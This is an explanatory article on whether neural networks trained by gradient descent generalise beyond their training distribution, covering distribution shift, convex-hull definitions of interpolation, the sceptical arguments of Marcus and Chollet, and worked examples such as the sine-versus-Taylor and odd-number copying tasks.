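# Can Neural Networks Trained by Gradient Descent Generalise Beyond Their Training Distribution?

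## Training, distributions and what lies beyond them

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct answers on inputs unlike the examples it learned from. Researchers have argued since at least the 1990s about how well neural networks, the models behind today's image recognition and chatbots, can do this. They agree that networks can handle new inputs similar to their training examples. A network trained on a million photographs of animals, for instance, will usually recognise a dog that appears in none of them. The dispute is about less familiar inputs, such as sums with more digits than any in training, or scenes that no training photograph resembles. Sceptics hold that there is no particular reason to expect a network's answers to be right on such inputs. Their opponents hold that, under conditions they try to specify, training can produce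 a network that answers correctly even on inputs far from its examples.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. We write $\theta$ for all the parameters together and $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's output on the input $x$.

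Training needs a score for how wrong an output is. This is the loss, $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$, where $y$ is the correct answer, usually called the label. For numerical answers a common loss is the squared difference between output and label. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from random parameters and repeats one small correction many times. It picks a small random batch $B_t$ of training examples, works out for every parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss on that batch, and moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it:

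$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{|B_t|} \sum_{(x,y) \in B_t} \nabla_\theta \, \ell\big(f_{\theta_t}(x), y\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists the slope for each parameter, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Popular variants such as Adam use earlier gradients to rescale each parameter's step, and the term SGD loosely includes them.

One step of gradient descent on a network with a single parameter, $f(x) = wx$, can change its output on inputs it wasn't trained on. The parameter starts at $w = 1$, and the training example is $x = 2$ with label 6. The output is 2, the squared error is 16 and its slope with respect to $w$ is $-16$, so a learning rate of 0.05 moves $w$ to 1.8. The output at $x = 2$ rises to 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. The output at $x = 10$ also rises, from 10 to 18, although there was no training example there. Parameters are shared between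 inputs, so a correction made for one input affects others. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how far these side effects reach in a network with a billion parameters, and whether they change outputs in a useful direction.

A low training loss does not show that a network has learned anything general. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet has the reader shuffle the labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so that the labels are unrelated to the images. The training loss still falls, but performance on held-back images does not improve. Practitioners therefore judge a network on examples kept out of training, and what this test shows depends on where those examples come from.

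### In distribution and out of it

Learning theory treats each training example, an input paired with a label, as an independent draw from a probability distribution $P$, called the training distribution. The support of $P$ is, roughly, the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. An in-distribution test uses new draws from $P$, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a different distribution.

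A test can be out of distribution even if none of its inputs are unusual. The joint distribution factors as $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely each label is for that input. Either factor can change between training and test.

Suppose an app names birds from photographs, and one in a hundred of its training photographs shows a kingfisher. One user lives by a river, and one in four of her photographs shows a kingfisher. Every kind of picture she takes occurs in the training distribution, and only the frequencies differ.

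If a model that estimates delivery times from distance is trained on trips of up to 20 kilometres, a 400-kilometre trip lies outside the support. An input can also lie outside the support even if all its parts are familiar, because support is a property of whole inputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, mention an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. An image of a camel on a lawn is outside the support of such a collection, even if many of the collection's other images show lawns.

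The relation between input and label can also change. A model may learn to predict house prices from 2010 sales, but years later an identical house on the same street has a different price. No fixed function from description to price can be right in both years unless the description includes the date. Failure under this kind of shift is therefore poor evidence about what SGD can learn, since a model that had learned the old relation perfectly would also fail.

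Researchers often call both the kingfishers and the 400-kilometre trip "covariate shift", a change in the inputs while the labelling rule stays fixed, and call the house-price case "concept shift". Using one term for the first two cases obscures a difference that greatly affects what a theorist can guarantee.

Xu and colleagues give the failure outside the support a precise measure. Let $g$ be the true function, $\mathcal{D}$ the support of the training distribution and $\mathcal{X}$ the larger domain of interest. The extrapolation error of a model $f$ is its expected loss on a distribution $\mathcal{P}$ that lives entirely on the part of the domain without training data:

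$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[\ell(f(x), g(x))\big], \qquad \mathcal{P} \text{ over } \mathcal{X} \setminus \mathcal{D}$$

### What the ordinary guarantees assume

The simplest guarantee comes from a held-out test set. If $m$ test examples are independent draws from $P$ and nobody used them to train or select the network, then the error rate on them differs from the true error rate under $P$ by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. With 10,000 test examples, the chance that the measured rate is off by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. The bound holds for any network, however it was produced.

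A second kind of guarantee goes from training error to true error. If the learner chooses among $N$ possible functions on the basis of $n$ examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error rate of whichever one it picks exceeds the training error rate by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For neural networks, this bound is usually too loose to be informative. A network with $d$ parameters stored in 32 bits each can represent up to $2^{32d}$ functions, so $\ln N$ is about $22d$, and the bound drops below 100 per cent only when the examples outnumber the parameters by roughly eleven to one. Yet many networks with more parameters than examples do well on in-distribution tests. To explain this, theorists study the inductive bias of training, which is whatever makes the method prefer one function over others that fit the same data.

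Both guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same $P$. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, includes this assumption when it defines the field's aim as accuracy on new examples "drawn from the same underlying population". The proofs need the assumption because they work by averaging over $P$. An error rate under $P$ weights each input by how often $P$ produces it, and does not limit how the errors are spread across inputs.

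If the bird app is wrong on 1 per cent of photographs in the training distribution, all of those errors might be kingfishers, and its error rate by the river would then be 25 per cent. A weaker guarantee still holds. If no input is more than $k$ times as frequent as before, and the labelling rule has not changed, the error rate can grow at most $k$-fold. No such $k$ exists for the delivery model, because inputs that had probability zero now have positive probability, so the error may be anything. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a network trained on sequences of up to 16 symbols and tested on sequences of 100, where the statistical guarantees fail completely. With house prices, the labelling rule itself has changed, so a model that was right about every house may now be wrong about all of them.

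A network can generalise beyond its training distribution even when nothing guarantees that it will. The one-parameter network above, trained to convergence on its single example, reaches $w = 3$. If the true rule is "multiply by three", its output is correct for inputs of 10 and a million. A sceptic who expects failure therefore needs an argument about networks and how they learn, in addition to the lack of a guarantee.

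### The sceptical argument

Put as plainly as possible, it has three premises.

1. Training examples constrain the learned function only at or near themselves.
2. Everywhere else, the bias of the learning method settles what the function does, and the task has no say in it.
3. That bias seldom matches the task.

If all three premises hold, a network that gives right answers far from its training data does so by luck, in the sense that nothing in the training procedure tied its behaviour there to the truth. Anyone who expects better than luck has to reject a premise or show that it is weaker than it looks.

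Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, come close to claiming that training alone cannot make a network generalise beyond its data. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, which in one dimension are straight lines joined at bends. They trained small networks with twelve available bends on the curve $x^2$, using between 5 and 150 evenly spaced examples. With more examples, the number of bends used barely changed, from 10 to 12, while the error fell about eightfold, from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data had mostly improved the placement of the bends, which it can do only in the region it covers. Beyond the last example, the final piece continues as a straight line. This is correct if the true function is straight there, but they write that "it seldom is". They acknowledge that some architectures do extrapolate, but credit the designer for building in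 the right structure beforehand.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) supports the first premise in particular. It uses the tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. After a network is trained on the digits 0 to 4, those digits form clean clusters under this measure, and the paper links higher accuracy to greater similarity between training and test data. It concludes that the network mainly memorises and interpolates within the training distribution.

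The best-known sceptic is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who argued in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) that the popular networks of the day could not extend a universal rule beyond what he called the training space. His standard example was a network that learned to copy even numbers but failed on odd ones. He also justified the second premise by arguing that after any finite set of examples "any output is possible" for a new input, so every learner has some bias that picks one. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he quoted Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, conceding that current methods seemed weak beyond the training distribution. He made the argument again, about language models, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM. Marcus has always accepted that networks do more than memorise. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost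 everything*, he recalls that his early networks managed "a modest amount of generalization" but got systematically worse far from the training space.

Chollet reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues that natural images fill only a thin, smooth surface (a manifold) inside the huge space of possible pixel arrays, and that a network that has learned the surface can fill in the gaps between examples on it. He contrasts this "local generalisation" with the "extreme generalization" of people, who can work out the physics of a moon landing and get it right in one or a few attempts, where a network would need thousands of trial launches. As an example of what happens off the surface, he describes an image classifier that has no sofas in its training data and labels a leopard-print sofa a leopard. *Deep Learning with Python* also claims that larger models have brought no progress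 on handling novelty since Chollet first raised the problem in 2017.

That last claim soon became outdated. In spring 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's statement that the top models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, and that a rapid rise would be real progress. By September, an OpenAI model had scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the result impressive and took it as vindication, since the model builds explicit symbolic descriptions of each game, which he had long said AI would need. He said the key question was how robust the ability is.

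Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Xu and colleagues accept that the bias of gradient descent determines how a network behaves outside the support of its training distribution, but prove that for some tasks and some training distributions this bias produces the correct function there. A bolder objection disputes the third premise. In the forum dialogue *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a participant named Lucius suggests that fitting a big enough function by SGD may crudely approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives most weight to the shortest programs consistent with the data. If so, and if the world's regularities tend to have short programs, the bias would match a great many tasks. Lucius acknowledges that the derivation involves "a lot of hand waving".

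### What "near" means

Much of this depends on the wording of the first premise, because where an input lies relative to the training data depends on the measure used. A photograph shifted a few pixels to the left may be further from the original, measured pixel by pixel, than a picture of something else, though to a person it looks the same. Other tests could be whether an input lies between training examples in the geometric sense (inside their convex hull), on Chollet's manifold, or in Marcus's training space, which contains every input whose individual feature values all occur somewhere in training.

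The support and the training space can differ even in tiny cases. If the only training inputs are the strings 101 and 011, then 111 is outside the support but inside the training space, because each position holds a 1 in at least one training string. If a network trains only on even numbers, 7 lies between 6 and 8 on the number line, but in binary it falls outside the training space because no training input ends in 1. Marcus was explicit that the boundary depends on the representation as well as on the examples. However, a network builds its own representations in its inner layers, and two inputs that start far apart may be close together a few layers in.

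The tangent kernel defines distance using the network itself, so that two inputs are near each other if training on one changes the output on the other. Under that definition the first premise can hardly be false, since it says only that examples influence whatever they influence. The premise becomes circular in the same way if "near" is implicitly taken to mean "wherever the network turned out to be right". The argument can rule something out only if the measure of distance is fixed before anyone looks at the results.

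## Interpolation and extrapolation

The first premise of the sceptical argument is often stated as "neural networks only interpolate". Whether that is true depends on what counts as lying between the training examples. Researchers have used several definitions, which lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

### The convex hull

Suppose each training input consists of two numbers, so that the training set is a scatter of points on a board. Hammer a nail into every point and let a rubber band snap tight around the nails. The region inside the band is the convex hull of the training set. In more dimensions the picture fails but the algebra stays the same. A point $x$ is in the hull of the examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ if it is a weighted average of them:

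$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i = 1$$

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) call a prediction interpolation if the input lies in the hull and extrapolation if it doesn't. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, they argue that for data with more than about 100 dimensions, interpolation "almost surely never happens". The slogan would then be false of every working image classifier, since even a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel.

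Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, divides the region outside the hull further. If all the nails lie on one straight line across the board, a new point may lie further along that line, which he calls extrapolation, or off it, which he calls hyperpolation. Hyperpolation is always possible when a training set has fewer examples than dimensions, because there are then directions in which the examples don't vary. A new point will almost never fall in the hull of such a set, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that computing the hull is useless in that case.

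### Why new points fall outside

The argument of Balestriero and colleagues doesn't need such sparse data, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, half of the volume lies in the outermost 0.7 per cent of the radius, so a point picked at random is usually just under the surface. A flat cut through that point, at right angles to the line from the centre, separates a small cap from the rest of the ball. The point can be in the hull only if some training example lies on the cut or in the cap, because an average of points on the near side of the cut is also on the near side. For a typical point, the cap holds less than one part in $10^{90}$ of the ball's volume, so no training set will have an example there.

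For the number of examples needed, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem from Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*. As they state it, a new point drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball almost surely falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones if $N$ is above a threshold, and almost surely outside if $N$ is below it, as $d$ grows. The threshold is

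$$N \approx \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For $d = 30$ this is $32{,}768 / 30$, or about 1,100 examples. For $d = 100$ it is about $10^{13}$, far more than any image collection contains.

This isn't quite what the theorem says, though the slip works against their own case. Bárány and Füredi asked when all $N$ points are corners of their own hull. With slightly fewer than $2^{d/2}$ points, almost surely every one of them is a corner, and with rather more, at least one has almost surely fallen inside the hull of the others. A single swallowed point among thousands is a long way from a hull that contains most new points. For that, the relevant result is in Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*. They prove that the hull fills a fraction $e^{-x}$ of the ball when the number of examples grows like

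$$N \approx \left(\frac{d}{2x}\right)^{d/2}$$

The chance of landing inside is 50% when $x = \ln 2$, and the formula then gives roughly $10^{20}$ examples at $d = 30$ and $10^{93}$ at $d = 100$.

Balestriero and colleagues found, using artificial data, that the number of examples needed for interpolation depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, rather than the dimension of the surface the data lie on. When they drew data from a one-dimensional path that kept turning into new dimensions, the number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the path visited. When they placed data in a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space, adding dimensions to the larger space made no difference. A circle shows why curvature matters. One number is enough to locate a point on it, yet no point on it is an average of other points on it.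 Chollet's thin surface of natural images has far fewer dimensions than pixel space, but this helps only to the extent that the surface is flat.

### Tests on real images

They then tested three standard image collections: MNIST's handwritten digits, the small colour photographs of CIFAR, and ImageNet, with about a million larger photographs. In pixel space they kept only part of each image, either a patch from the centre or a blurred and shrunken copy, and counted how many test images fell in the hull of the training images. The proportion fell exponentially with the number of dimensions kept and was negligible well before they reached the full image.

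Interpolation might still happen inside the network, where each layer turns the image into a new list of numbers, often called an embedding. To test this, the researchers took the 512-number embeddings of ResNet18, a common image network, after training on ImageNet, and picked 10, 20 or 30 dimensions at random. For comparison, they also used a random linear projection, which involves no learning. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull.

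| Images and embedding | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained ResNet18 | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR, trained ResNet18 | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet, trained ResNet18 | 90 | 26 | 1 |
| MNIST, random projection | 83 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR, random projection | 89 | 41 | 15 |
| ImageNet, random projection | 81 | 48 | 22 |

Learned features did not reliably bring more test images inside the hull. At 30 dimensions, they put more MNIST images in the hull than the random projection did, but fewer from the other two collections, and their MNIST figure varied by 12 points either way. The figures for all 512 dimensions cannot be higher, because a point inside the full hull stays inside when some coordinates are dropped. The results also fit the corrected threshold better than the cited one. The cited threshold for 30 dimensions is 1,100 training images, so with 50,000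 or more, nearly every test image should have been inside. However, the threshold assumes points spread uniformly through a ball, and real embeddings aren't spread that way.

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had already found that every test image of MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the hull when all the pixels are used. For CIFAR-10, the same was true in a 64-dimensional layer near the output of a trained ResNet. He also measured how far outside the images were by computing the distance from each one to the nearest point of the hull. The furthest CIFAR-10 image was about 3,500 units away, while two training images are on average 4,838 units apart and the hull is 13,621 units across. That distance is too large to dismiss as noise, and the change needed to move an image into the hull tended to affect the object it depicts. But random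 points would have been much further away. Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set, and distinguishes it from asking a network trained on shoes to find tumours in liver scans.

That distinction limits the hull result's force against the sceptic. Whether a test image is in the pixel-space hull depends only on the data, not on the network. A program that stored all the training images and copied the label of the closest one would also be extrapolating in this sense whenever it named a new digit correctly, but nobody would cite it as evidence of generalisation beyond the data. So the hull result refutes the slogan as literally stated, but it gives no reason to expect correct answers on inputs that are unfamiliar in any ordinary sense. Balestriero and colleagues come close to conceding this. They conclude that interpolation and extrapolation, defined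 this way, are poor indicators of performance, and that the field needs better geometric definitions.

### The same points in other coordinates

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but objects to the choice of space. His simplest illustration has two neurons and a stimulus that varies along a line. Each neuron's response follows a bell curve that peaks at one position on the line.

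Suppose neuron A peaks at position 0 and neuron B at position 1, and each response is $e^{-s^2/2}$ at a distance $s$ from the peak. The training examples are the stimuli at 0 and 1, and the test stimulus is at 0.5. On the line, the test stimulus is halfway between the examples and so inside their hull. When the stimuli are plotted by the responses of the two neurons, the training examples are at (1, 0.61) and (0.61, 1), and their hull is the straight segment between these points, with its midpoint at (0.80, 0.80). The test stimulus is at (0.88, 0.88), which is not on the segment. Every other stimulus between 0 and 1 is also off the segment, because the responses trace an arc. With 512 neurons instead of two, the curve can bend in many more directions, and an input that lies between two others in every way that matters to a person can be outside the hull of the neural activities.

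As in the circle example, the data lie on a curved surface. Balestriero and colleagues conclude from the curvature that low-dimensional data don't make interpolation more likely, while Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that one should flatten the surface before judging whether a new point lies between the training points.

He did the straightening with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. He first trained ordinary classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with a last hidden layer of 128 units, and froze them. He then trained the autoencoder to rebuild those 128 activities from only 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, and fed the rebuilt activities back into the frozen classifier. If the accuracy on test images stays the same, those few numbers contain whatever the classifier's decision depends on. He checked the method on artificial data with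 a known number of dimensions, and it recovered the right number.

For the real images, eight numbers or even four were enough, and the more accurate networks needed fewer. In spaces with so few dimensions, the vast majority of test images lay in the hull of the training images, so these classifiers were interpolating by the definition of Balestriero and colleagues.

Those three had anticipated part of this. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which is an average of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular techniques. In the results, many corners seem to be surrounded by other corners, so reducing the dimension of data can create the appearance of interpolation. The accuracy check partly answers this concern, since a reduction that destroyed the information the classifier needs would have caused errors. But sorting images into ten classes requires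 fairly little information, and the check can't detect what else the reduction discarded.

### Closeness and local generalisation

Bonnasse-Gahot also found that an image's distance from its nearest training example predicted whether the classifier would be right better than hull membership did. With 16 numbers in the middle layer, only about half of the test images fell in the hull, so he could compare images inside and outside it. He fitted a statistical model that predicted the classifier's success on each image from both distance and hull membership. The effect of hull membership varied across networks and data sets. Images outside the hull but close to a training example were usually classified correctly, while those inside the hull but far from any example were more likely to be misclassified.

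He takes this as support for what Chollet calls local generalisation. In a 2017 blog post, reproduced in *Deep learning* (2017), Chollet wrote that a network's mapping "quickly stops making sense if new inputs differ even slightly" from those in training. This is wrong if the difference is measured in pixels, since classifiers often cope with a shifted object or a new background. Chollet's later account is more careful, because he measures the difference along the surface of natural images. He has since extended the view to language models. In *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, he describes them as limited to "interpolative retrieval" unless they are combined with search or adapted to the task at hand.

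Bonnasse-Gahot's result shows that distance and error go together in these networks, but does not establish whether distance causes the errors. Training gathers the examples of each class into a cluster in the last hidden layer, because clustered examples are easy to separate. An image that the network classifies with low confidence will tend to land away from the clusters, so its distance from the training examples partly reflects the network's uncertainty. Badly written digits would also be both far from the others and hard to read. One of his measures, the distance to the nearest example of the correct class, cannot be computed without knowing the correct answer.

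Both studies also examined image classifiers that are small by current standards, with test images from the same collections as the training images. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) judges that Balestriero and Chollet are probably both right, since most predictions are outside the hull but close to interpolation on the surface. He adds that networks are likely to extrapolate poorly beyond the surface. That may be true, but neither study is evidence for it, because neither tested inputs of a new kind.

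### Three criteria and their hard cases

Hull, support and learned distance each go wrong somewhere, and they go wrong in different places.

The pixel-by-pixel average of a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 from the training set is inside the convex hull of the training images, but it looks like two digits superimposed and usually isn't a digit. Alex's Notes, a reader's summary of Chollet's book, explains the surface by noting that the halfway point between two digits along it is another digit, whereas the halfway point in pixel space usually isn't. An ordinary new 3 is outside the hull, so the hull criterion wrongly counts it as extrapolation and the average as interpolation.

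The support of the training distribution classifies the double exposure correctly, provided that such an image has no chance of appearing in the collection, but it is a poor criterion for rare events. If the 10,000 trips used to train the delivery-time model were all under 20 kilometres, a 400-kilometre trip could still be inside or outside the support. It is outside if longer trips were impossible under the training distribution, and inside if such a trip had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. The training set and the trained network are the same in both cases, so whether the trip is inside the support can't explain how the network behaves.

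In practice, researchers estimate where the data are dense. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) does this with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every training example and adds the bumps up. Test points where the total is high count as interpolation, and the rest count as extrapolation. This removes the problem of the one-in-a-billion trip, since an event that never occurred contributes no bump. However, the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation depends on how wide the researchers make the bumps.

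An input can be close to the training data in a network's learned representation and still get a wrong answer. A classifier that mislabels Chollet's leopard-print sofa as a leopard has presumably placed it close to the leopards in its training data. This closeness also depends on the network. A network that has learned to ignore shape will place inputs of different shapes close together, while another trained on the same photographs may keep them apart.

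The network's measure can also differ from visual similarity. In the tangent-kernel experiment of *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, the network was trained on the digit 1 but not the digit 7. The 7s formed no distinct cluster, even though they look like 1s.

For a classifier that reads new MNIST digits correctly, the slogan is false under the hull criterion in pixel space, and every correct answer is a counterexample. Under the support criterion it is trivially true of this test, because the test digits come from the same distribution as the training digits. In Bonnasse-Gahot's small latent space it is true of most of the test digits, which is at least a finding about the network. The forum post *The Extrapolation Problem* claims that networks fail outside an "interpolation zone" and that more data only widens the zone. Digit recognition refutes this claim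 if the zone is the pixel-space hull, but the claim remains open if the zone is defined by a learned distance.

A learned distance is therefore the sceptic's most promising way to define "near", as long as the definition doesn't become circular in the way described earlier. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, shows how easily that happens. It uses "interpolation" to mean applying a model to systems on which it can be expected to be accurate, and then notes that one can judge this "only after application". Under that usage, a model can never succeed at extrapolation. A sceptic who uses a learned distance can avoid this problem by freezing the network and setting a cut-off in advance. Correct answers beyond the cut-off would then count against the first premise.

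## What training examples leave undetermined

Part of the first premise is beyond dispute. Take any function $f$ that fits the examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and add something that is zero at every one of them:

$$f_c(x) = f(x) + c\,(x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_N)$$

The new function fits the examples exactly as well for every value of $c$. At any other input, a suitable $c$ makes it equal to any number. The examples alone therefore don't determine the answer at other inputs, whether the learner is a neural network or a person. How much this matters for a particular network and training method remains an open question.

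### Two curves that agree on a window

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, studied a case where both candidates are ordinary functions. One is $\sin(x)$. The other is its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, a standard approximation:

$$T_9(x) = x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}$$

Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the sine and the polynomial never differ by more than 0.007. The sine is zero at both $2\pi$ and $3\pi$, but the polynomial is about 12 at $2\pi$ and nearly 800 at $3\pi$.

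In one experiment, a network was trained on noise-free values of the sine from the window $[-\pi, \pi]$ and tested on $[\pi, 3\pi]$. It had five hidden layers of 256 units, each using tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. The error is the average miss divided by the average size of the true value, so a network that always output zero would have an error of 100 per cent. The network's error was 0.3 per cent inside the training window and 155.9 per cent outside it. The outside error was large because the network's curve levels off while the sine keeps oscillating. (A ReLU network would have continued in a straight line.) When the same network was given the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ as its input instead of $x$, the error outside the window was 0.3 per cent.

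The pair is a point on a circle, and $x$ and $x - 2\pi$ give the same point. Every test input therefore coincides with a training input in the new coordinates, so extrapolation in $x$ becomes interpolation on the circle. The first number in the pair is also the answer, $\sin x$, so the network only has to copy it to the output. The experiment shows how much the choice of inputs can help a network extrapolate in $x$, but not that a network could discover the repetition by itself.

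They also trained models on values of the polynomial. The table gives percentage errors outside the window against each of the two functions. TimesFM is a forecasting model already trained on other time series.

| Model and input | Source of the data | Error against sine | Error against polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh network, $x$ | sine | 155.9 | 100.6 |
| Tanh network, $x$ | polynomial | 154.3 | 100.5 |
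| Tanh network, $(\sin x, \cos x)$ | sine | 0.3 | 99.8 |
| TimesFM, raw values | sine | 8.9 | 99.8 |
| TimesFM, raw values | polynomial | 9.5 | 99.8 |

The tanh network's errors hardly depended on which function had produced its data, as the second premise predicts. TimesFM continued both series as a sine wave. Its earlier training had biased it toward repetition, which was right for one function and wrong for the other.

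A network can extrapolate badly even when its inputs make the rule linear. Aguilar and colleagues also predicted the orbital periods of real planets, training on orbits less than half as wide as the Earth's and testing on wider ones. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of the orbit's size and the star's mass. Linear regression on those logarithms was off by 3.8 per cent on the wider orbits. A network given the same logarithms was off by 60.9 per cent, not much better than a network given the raw numbers, which was off by 79.0 per cent.

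### How much noise hides the difference

Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how well data from the window can tell two candidates apart. Suppose the candidates differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on the window (as a root mean square over the training distribution), and each of $n$ independent examples has a label with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Then take any procedure that uses only those examples to choose between the candidates. In the worse of the two cases, its chance of choosing correctly is at most

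$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is one half at zero and rises towards one. Choosing whichever candidate does better on held-out data from the window is one such procedure.

For the sine and its polynomial, with inputs spread evenly over the window, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.00145. With 1,000 examples and noise of 0.1, the limit is 59 per cent, little better than chance, and raising it to 95 per cent takes about 51,000 examples. With noise of 0.001, the same 1,000 examples raise the limit to practically 100 per cent, so it no longer restricts anything. The sine experiment had no noise. As Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge, their theorem restricts nothing there, so it can't explain why the network failed. The sceptic's logical point holds even without noise, because a function that follows the sine up to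 $\pi$ and then continues in a straight line has $\varepsilon = 0$, and no number of examples from the window can distinguish it from the sine.

In practice, data from the window can still help the learner choose if it considers only a few candidates. In 300 noise-free trials, the researchers used cross-validation to choose among four sets of input features for the sine, scoring each set on portions of the training data held back in turn. This method selected the correct set, the periodic features, 81.3 per cent of the time. The researchers count this as a failure, but a random choice would have been right only a quarter of the time. When they scored the candidates on a strip just beyond the window instead, they selected the correct set every time, but this requires data from outside the window.

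The wrong candidate can also have the better held-out score. In a related test with several periodic inputs, features with a frequency 10 per cent too low gave a smaller error than the correct features inside the window (0.004 against 0.008), but an error about thirty times larger outside it.

### Copying odd numbers

In Marcus's 1998 identity task, a network learns to copy even numbers but fails on odd ones. The task has only 32 possible inputs, the five-digit binary numbers from 00000 to 11111.

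A single linear layer is simple enough to work through by hand. Each output is $o = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, where $b$ is an adjustable constant called the bias. With target $y$ and squared error, one step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(o-y)\,x_i, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\,(o-y)$$

averaged over the batch, with constant factors absorbed into the learning rate $\eta$. Start all the parameters at zero and code the digits as the numbers 0 and 1. The last input is 0 in every training example, so every change to a weight attached to it is multiplied by zero, and those weights never move. The last output starts at 0, which is already its target, so nothing else feeding it moves either. The other four outputs learn to copy their digits. Given 00111, which is 7, the trained layer answers 00110, which is 6.

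Marcus had described this function, which leaves even numbers unchanged and subtracts one from odd numbers, as an alternative to copying. It fits the training data perfectly. If the weights start at random values instead of zero, those attached to the last input never change, and the network's answers for odd numbers depend on them.

If the digits are instead coded as $-1$ and $+1$, the last input and the last target are both always $-1$ in training. The last output starts at 0, so $o - y = 1$, and the first update raises the weight from the last input by $\eta$ and lowers the bias by $\eta$. They keep moving by equal and opposite amounts until $-w + b = -1$, which happens at $w = \tfrac12$ and $b = -\tfrac12$. The other weights into this output stay at zero because their inputs are $+1$ as often as $-1$, so the changes cancel. For an odd number the last input is $+1$, and the last output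 is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$, halfway between the two digits. The examples fit "copy the last digit" and "always answer $-1$" equally well, and gradient descent reaches a solution midway between the two rules.

Small changes to the design break the tie. Without a bias, the weight alone must fit the data, so it ends at 1 and the model copies odd numbers correctly. A learner could also settle the tie the wrong way. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) works out which polynomial fits the training data with the fewest high-degree terms when some inputs never vary. In the simplest cases, this polynomial replaces those inputs with constants. A learner that favoured this polynomial would end every number with $-1$, and so get every odd number wrong.

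Marcus concluded that feedforward and simple recurrent networks could not learn to extend such a rule outside the training space. Weights that copy all five digits do exist, but training doesn't reach them, because what a network learns at one digit doesn't affect the weights at another. He reported that adding hidden layers or units made no difference.

Later papers turned this into theorems about symmetry. Suppose a learner is taught that the two-letter words AA and BB are good and AB is bad, then has to rate YY and YZ without having seen Y or Z before. Swapping Y and Z in the second position changes nothing in the training data, but turns YY into YZ. If the learning algorithm gives the same ratings when such a swap is applied to both the training data and the test word, it must rate YY and YZ the same. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016)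 shows that feedforward networks have this limitation regardless of how many hidden layers they have. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) extends the analysis to deep networks trained by gradient descent, for some common ways of encoding the letters.

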